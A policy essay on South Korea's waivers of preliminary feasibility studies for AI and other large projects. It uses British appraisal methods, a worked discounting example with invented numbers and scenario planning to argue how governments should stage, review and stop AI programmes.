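Gwangju got 600 billion won for a second phase of its AI programme without a preliminary feasibility study. The Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju City Finalizes Exemption from Preliminary Feasibility Study* reports that the city applied for the exemption in September 2024 and received it 11 months later, after dozens of visits to the presidential office and ministries. The process took nearly half as long as an average study.

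The project's expected economic impact of 1.5 trillion won seems to be the sum of 983 billion won of extra production and 494 billion won of extra value added. But value added is the part of production that remains after subtracting the cost of inputs, so the total counts it twice. The value added alone is less than the project's 600 billion won budget. Such estimates mostly measure the activity that any large spending creates, and leave out the possible long-term gains from better technology. An estimate of those gains would have been much more useful for judging whether the project was worthwhile.

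Exempted projects still go through a shorter review of whether the plan and budget are adequate, and this may affect costs. In July 2026 the Gyeongnam and Jeonbuk projects together came to 1.41 trillion won over five years, according to 송 (2026), in *경남·전북에 5년간 1조 4131억 규모 ‘피지컬 AI 메가프로젝트’ 뜬다*. Unless Jeonbuk's project is much smaller than Gyeongnam's, Gyeongnam's budget must have been cut from its original one trillion won.

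The reform of February 2026 abolished the preliminary feasibility study only for research, so other large projects still needed exemptions. Financial News' *Semiconductor, AI, and Regional Medical School Projects Exempted from Preliminary Feasibility Reviews* (2026) reports that the Cabinet granted many of them on 25 August 2026. They covered a cluster of AI data centres, the commercialisation of South Korean AI chips, a national library of manufacturing data, and trials of physical AI on farms and in small factories. Power and water systems for the chip plants were also exempted, as were birth grants and child allowances, which suggests that the government was not using exemptions only for technologies that might soon be out of date.

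### Speed and scrutiny

The case for speed is strongest for research. In January 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, warned that the country would miss its chance if its research fell behind schedule. Yeon (2026) agreed in *Streamlining Reviews and Approvals Is the Key to R&D Innovation*, and contrasted South Korea's procedures with the concentrated state support behind the Chinese robot maker Unitree.

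However, most of Yeon's examples are delays that a faster feasibility review would not have shortened. Quantum researchers were waiting for permission to buy equipment, and the 2.5 trillion won National AI Computing Center was behind schedule because officials had not chosen a private operator. The August 2025 exemptions did not bring immediate results, as the trials in Gyeongnam and Jeonbuk began only in August 2026, according to Money Today's *Even if China has robots, it's not everything*.

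Experts fear that a president, minister or influential official could now get tens or hundreds of billions of won for a favourite idea, according to 정 (2026) in *예타 사라진 대형 R&D 사업…제대로 안착할까*. The Future Response Fund, which parliament has set at 201.5 trillion won, makes this a reasonable concern. Only one of its 77 new projects had formally gone through the preliminary feasibility study, according to 이데일리's *미래기금 신규사업 77개 중 예타 통과는 1건뿐* (2026). The government answered that the Cabinet had exempted many of the others, which makes them legal but does not show that they are worth funding.

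Projects that skipped the study for 2027 have a total cost of 138 trillion won, and 110 trillion of that is in the fund, according to 이데일리's *내년 예타면제 사업, 미래대응기금에 80% 몰려* (2026). Much of the money is probably for purposes other than AI. The same report found no procedure for reassessing an exempted project if it later grows, so officials could start with a modest plan and expand it. In August 2026, members of both main parties asked for stronger parliamentary control, and opposition members feared that the government would treat the fund as pocket money (박, 2026, *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요”*).

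The programmes still receive some scrutiny. For the 2027 budget, 166 outside experts reviewed research projects from 32 ministries and agencies, with an AI system to help find duplicates, according to The Asia Business Daily's *R&D Budget Overhaul Begins*. Parliament's budget office also examines proposals. iNews24's *야당, AI혁신추진단 내년 예산 전액 삭감 추진* (2026) reports that the office warned that several government AI services, including "AI for Everyone", were too similar. But reviewers assessing a whole year's research budget cannot spend much time on any one programme.

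The argument from uncertainty justifies a different review for AGI research, because nobody can calculate its return, but not an exemption for data centres, power lines or water systems. Engineers know roughly what these cost, and officials can ask which companies have agreed to use them. The government exempted an entire cluster of AI data centres from the study. Ten days later, it chose five smaller or more specialised research facilities, including a computing centre for scientific data, for a detailed eight-month review. Large AI facilities deserve at least as much attention when their costs and customers can be measured.

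### Britain's Green Book

The UK Treasury's *Green Book* sets out how officials should compare the costs and benefits of a proposal, and relies more on these methods than on one compulsory study. For a large project, officials normally prepare three versions of a business case, each more detailed than the last, and ministers can stop or change the project at each stage. South Korea's new review of research infrastructure works similarly, while its five-month review of research programmes is closer to a single decision.

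Under the 2022 edition, officials discounted most costs and benefits by 3.5 percent a year. One percentage point covered risks so severe or unpredictable that appraisers would normally leave them out, such as rapid technological change that makes a project obsolete. That allowance seems generous for a bridge but is far too low for a national AI model, which a foreign company could overtake within months. Officials would need to estimate the risk of obsolescence separately.

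The Treasury also tells officials to correct for optimism. Its 2013 guidance, based on earlier projects, put the underestimate of capital costs for equipment and development projects at 10 to 200 percent. The wide range is a sensible warning for governments planning to build robots or AI systems nobody has built before.

Officials also calculate "switching values", which show how far an assumption would have to change to alter the decision. These are especially useful for AGI, because a ministry may not know whether the chance of success is 30 or 50 percent. It can still work out that the programme is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40 percent, and ask its advisers whether they think it is.

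### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A government considers a programme that costs 1,000 at the start of each year from 2027 to 2031. If it succeeds, the country gains 21,000, which covers everything from profits to leverage. The result depends on when the technology arrives:

- If it arrives early, foreign companies will probably get there first. The programme has a 10 percent chance of success and pays off in 2032.
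- If it arrives in 2033, the programme will have finished at a good time. It has a 40 percent chance of success and pays off that year.
- If it arrives in 2040, much of the work will be out of date and the team will have dispersed. The programme has a 20 percent chance of success and pays off in 2040.

Money in the future is worth less than money now, so the government discounts everything to 2027 at 4 percent a year. A payment one year later is divided by 1.04, a payment two years later by 1.04², and so on. The five annual costs become:

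1,000 + 962 + 925 + 889 + 855 = about 4,630

The next table does the same for the benefits. It discounts the 21,000, multiplies it by the chance of success, and subtracts the cost.

| Arrival | 21,000 discounted to 2027 | Chance of success | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (paid 2032) | 17,260 | 10% | 1,726 | −2,904 |
| 2033 | 16,597 | 40% | 6,639 | +2,009 |
| 2040 | 12,612 | 20% | 2,522 | −2,107 |

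The programme is worthwhile only in the middle case, so the decision depends on how likely that case is. Suppose the government's advisers put the odds of early, middle and late arrival at 30, 40 and 30 percent. The programme's net value is:

0.3 × (−2,904) + 0.4 × 2,009 + 0.3 × (−2,107) = about −700

If the odds are 20, 60 and 20 percent instead, it is:

0.2 × (−2,904) + 0.6 × 2,009 + 0.2 × (−2,107) = about +200

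When the advisers move only ten percentage points of probability from each extreme to the middle case, the recommendation changes from rejection to approval. Some well-known forecasters changed their views by more than that during 2026. If early and late arrival are equally likely, the programme breaks even when the middle case has a probability of about 56 percent, and no forecaster can reliably distinguish 50 percent from 60 percent for an event like this.

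The discount rate matters much less than the odds. At the British rate of 3.5 percent, the two values would be about −600 and +320. Changing the rate by half a percentage point changes the result by only about 100, while the shift in the odds changes it by 900.

### The value of being able to stop

Now suppose the government learns the timing after two years, before it makes the third payment. It cannot recover the 1,000 + 962 = 1,962 it has already spent, so it should compare only the remaining cost, about 2,668, with the expected benefit. It should continue in the middle case, where the benefit is 6,639, and stop in the early and late cases, where the benefits are 1,726 and 2,522.

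With odds of 30, 40 and 30 percent, the programme's value becomes:

0.4 × 2,009 − 0.6 × 1,962 = about −370

With odds of 20, 60 and 20 percent, it becomes:

0.6 × 2,009 − 0.4 × 1,962 = about +420

The right to stop is therefore worth about 330 with the first set of odds and 220 with the second, because it is worth more when a bad outcome is more likely. With this right, the programme needs a probability of about 49 percent for the middle case to break even, down from 56 percent. But with the first set of odds it still doesn't break even on average, because the government loses the first two payments more often than not.

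Spending less at the start would help more. Suppose the government paid 500 in each of the first two years and about 1,370 in each of the next three, which has the same total value in 2027 money. It would then have spent only 981 when it learned the timing. If the slower start did not reduce the chance of success, the programme's value would rise to about +215 with the first set of odds and +810 with the second. This is a good argument for South Korea's new rule that a ministry receives only design or development money until a technology is mature.

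The South Korean frontier model project does nearly the opposite, spending most of its 2027 money on processors. If the government ended the project, it could reuse or sell them, but it would be least likely to get a good price if the project failed because much better processors had appeared.

The calculation overstates the value of being able to stop because it assumes the government learns the timing for certain. Suppose its advisers tell it after two years whether the middle case is coming, and are right 80 percent of the time. If the early, middle and late cases have probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent, always following this advice would reduce the programme's expected value from +200 to about −100. The government would sometimes stop in the middle case and give up nearly 4,000, whereas stopping correctly saves only about 940 in the early case and 150 in the late one. It should act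 on a recommendation to stop only if the advisers are right more than about 92 percent of the time.

The value of a review after two years depends on whether the evidence will be much better by then. Factory trials will probably provide much better evidence in that time, but expert opinions about AGI may not become much more informative.

### Uncertainty about success, cost and leverage

The chances of success are as uncertain as the dates. With the more favourable odds and no right to stop, the programme has a positive value only if its chance of success in the middle case is at least 38 percent. At 35 percent it would lose about 300. Earlier national programmes are little help in estimating the chance this precisely, because there have been few attempts to build general machine intelligence and the best-known ones failed.

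A cost overrun would have a similar effect. If every payment were 10 percent higher, which is the bottom of the British range for equipment and development, the favourable value would fall from +200 to −260.

Leverage is even harder to include because it has no market price. With the less favourable odds, success would have to be worth about 24,700, instead of 21,000, for the programme to break even. A minister who wanted it approved could therefore claim that success would bring bargaining power worth the extra 3,700. Reviewers could not easily disprove this, but they could ask which country would depend on the product, how long it would need to find a replacement and what decision South Korea hoped to influence. If the ministry could not answer, reviewers should leave out the 3,700.

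A government can also fund several designs when it does not know which is best. Song Chang-jong, a science ministry official, told a meeting in August 2026 that the ministry would support "as many diverse attempts as possible" in physical AI from 2027. He argued that nobody had yet found the right technical design and that South Korean companies, unlike large foreign technology companies, could not bear the cost of repeated failure alone.

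This approach can work well if the attempts differ enough. Ten projects that each have a 10 percent chance of success have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success, if their results are unrelated. If all ten rely on the same kind of training data, they will all fail if that data proves inadequate, and the chance of at least one success may be little better than 10 percent. Small first payments to many teams, followed by larger ones to the best, would let the government try a variety of approaches and keep the option to stop, provided it is willing to end the weaker projects.

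### Why governments find it hard to stop

The competition to build a South Korean foundation model shows that a government can stop funding a team partway through a programme. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government launched the competition in June 2025 with five teams and had cut the number to three by September 2026. Well-known companies, including Naver and Kakao, were among those eliminated. The government funded the teams in stages, as the worked example favours, with public rules and a date for each decision.

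Dropping a team is easier than ending a whole programme. In September, reports that the ministry was considering whether to go ahead with the final round caused uncertainty, and Bae responded on Facebook that the project would continue. A month earlier, he had said that its evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". An industry official told Nam that the government should link any new frontier project to the existing one because the companies had already committed significant resources. The government eventually kept the competition and added the frontier project.

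That may have been the right choice, but the companies' past spending was a poor reason for it. That money is gone whether or not the competition continues.

Changing their minds also hurts ministers politically. When the government explained that American and Chinese models had advanced, the independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon replied that they had already been advancing in 2025 and said, "What was lacking was our strategy." A minister who reviews a programme honestly may therefore face more criticism than one who lets it run. If he stops it, opponents can call it a waste of money, and nobody will see the later losses he avoided.

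The people who benefit from a programme are also easier to identify than those who pay for it. Gwangju hung a banner on a central building to celebrate its exemption, and planned to attract 1,000 AI companies. If the government cancelled the programme in 2028, those companies and their workers would know exactly what they had lost, while each South Korean taxpayer would save only a tiny amount.

Even a small and troubled scheme can be hard to end. iNews24 found that a government unit that develops AI services for the public had tried to hire 26 specialists and was on course to get seven. The opposition wanted to cancel the unit's entire 2027 budget of 6.8 billion won, partly because its work overlapped with other services, but a parliamentary subcommittee put off the decision. There was a fair case for giving the unit longer because it was only four months old, but supporters of almost every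 struggling programme can make a similar case.

Some of the fund's rules add to the problem. The government proposed letting local authorities spend certain subsidies over three years (이, 2026, *미래기금 지방 보조사업비 3년간 쓴다…회계연도 예외 더 길게*). They would not have to rush to spend the money before the end of the year, but parliament would have fewer natural points at which to ask for results.

The government may eventually have to stop some promising programmes for lack of money. *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려* (임, 2026) reports concern that the extra tax revenue behind the fund could end in 2029. Ministers would then have to borrow or cut spending. If they cut every programme by the same percentage, promising robot projects would lose funding along with hopeless ones.

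A programme would be easier to stop if it ended automatically unless ministers renewed it, because nobody would have to take the blame for cancelling it. People outside the ministry that runs the programme should decide whether to renew it, and they should publish their test before the first payment is made. Japan's conditional support for robot AI partly follows this approach, but the industry ministry still judges the progress.

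### Planning for several futures

A ministry can also test its plans against several possible futures instead of choosing one forecast. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who had built AI systems for the US government, made an influential proposal of this kind in "Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions:

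1. Will AI progress accelerate towards superintelligence, or level off for a long time?
2. Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be difficult and expensive?
3. Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or mainly planning to copy and apply it?

The three questions each have two possible answers, which gives eight scenarios. If superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, and China is racing, the United States might consider a new Manhattan Project. If progress levels off, copying is easy and China is not racing, the United States would mainly compete to get other countries to adopt American systems, and would have much less reason to spend public money on frontier AI.

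They want policymakers to choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. Policymakers should then ask which policies would also work in other worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do serious damage if the assumptions behind them were wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each world, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one to another.

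Sullivan and Feldman name computing power, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people and energy as investments that do well in almost every scenario. A national champion, meaning a single favoured AI company, does worse. They argue that if rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, it would add little security because others would soon have whatever it built. This concern applies to South Korea's frontier model project, which may bring the country's best developers together in one company.

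A ministry outside the United States would need to make some changes to the method before using it. Whether China is racing probably matters less to South Korea than whether American companies will be allowed to keep selling it models and processors. Sullivan and Feldman accept that planners may need other questions. Their three questions also leave out dates, which determined the result in the worked example. Superintelligence arriving in 2028 calls for different spending than superintelligence arriving in 2045, even if the answers to all three questions are the same.

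The United States can also afford to prepare for eight worlds more easily than a smaller country can. A smaller government that split its money evenly among them might end up with eight programmes, each too small to succeed. South Korea could instead write eight plans cheaply and fund only the few investments that appear in most of them.

*Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, divides the future differently, by whether automated research leads to rapid progress and whether one dominant developer or several competitors control advanced AI. It describes five scenarios with two endings each. The first variable is more closely related to timing, which makes this version somewhat more useful for a budget.

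Chorev and Predd (2025) take another approach in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, noting that events often force national security leaders to deal with problems they did not choose. Assuming the worst makes sense for emergency plans, which cost little compared with the disasters they address. It is less helpful for deciding whether to invest, because the worst case can support either choice. In the worked example, the worst financial result comes from paying for the programme and seeing the technology arrive early. A defence minister might think it worse to have no programme when a foreign supplier cuts the country off.

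### Signs that should change a programme's funding

Scenario planning is useful only if officials know what evidence would make them act. They can observe each of the following signs, and each has a fairly clear effect on a programme's value.

| Sign | What it suggests | Change in funding |
|---|---|---|
| Factory trials meet their targets during ordinary shifts | Useful robots are close | Move money from trials to parts and production |
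| Robots fail in the same way after two rounds of trials | They lack a basic ability | Pause demonstrations and fund research on that ability |
| A free model does as well as the national one on ministries' own tasks | The national model adds little protection | Stop training new versions; keep the staff and computers to run models |
| Another government restricts a model, or leading developers stop publishing theirs | Domestic alternatives are worth more | Pay for a tested fallback |
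| Foreign customers approve a rival's robot part | Replacement time is falling | Support the next part, not more output of the old one |
| Companies fail to raise matching money | Investors doubt the plan | Hold back the next public payment |
| AI research speeds up at several laboratories | Early arrival is more likely | Review sooner and avoid long hardware contracts |

Some programmes already have targets that could serve as tests. Companies in the Gyeongnam project expect physical AI to cut process set-up time by 60 percent, defects by 50 percent and dependence on skilled operators by 30 percent. Officials would learn far more from measuring all three before the robots arrive and again after a year than from counting the robots installed. They should also compare the results with those of similar factories outside the project, because defects might have fallen anyway.

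No single sign should be enough to cancel a programme. A company may fail to raise matching money because interest rates have risen, and one laboratory's account of its own speed is weak evidence about the whole industry. Officials could require two independent signs before cancelling, but only one before delaying a payment, since a short delay is much easier to reverse.

The last sign in the table, news that AGI is close, will be the hardest to act on because it usually brings calls to spend more, while in the worked example the programme loses most when AGI arrives early. A government should heed those calls if it has a good chance of buying or building something useful in time. But a ministry whose model would be ready in 2032 gains nothing by doubling its budget after learning that foreign companies will have a better one in 2029. It would do better to spend the money on access to those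 models, computers to run them and a fallback in case the access ends.
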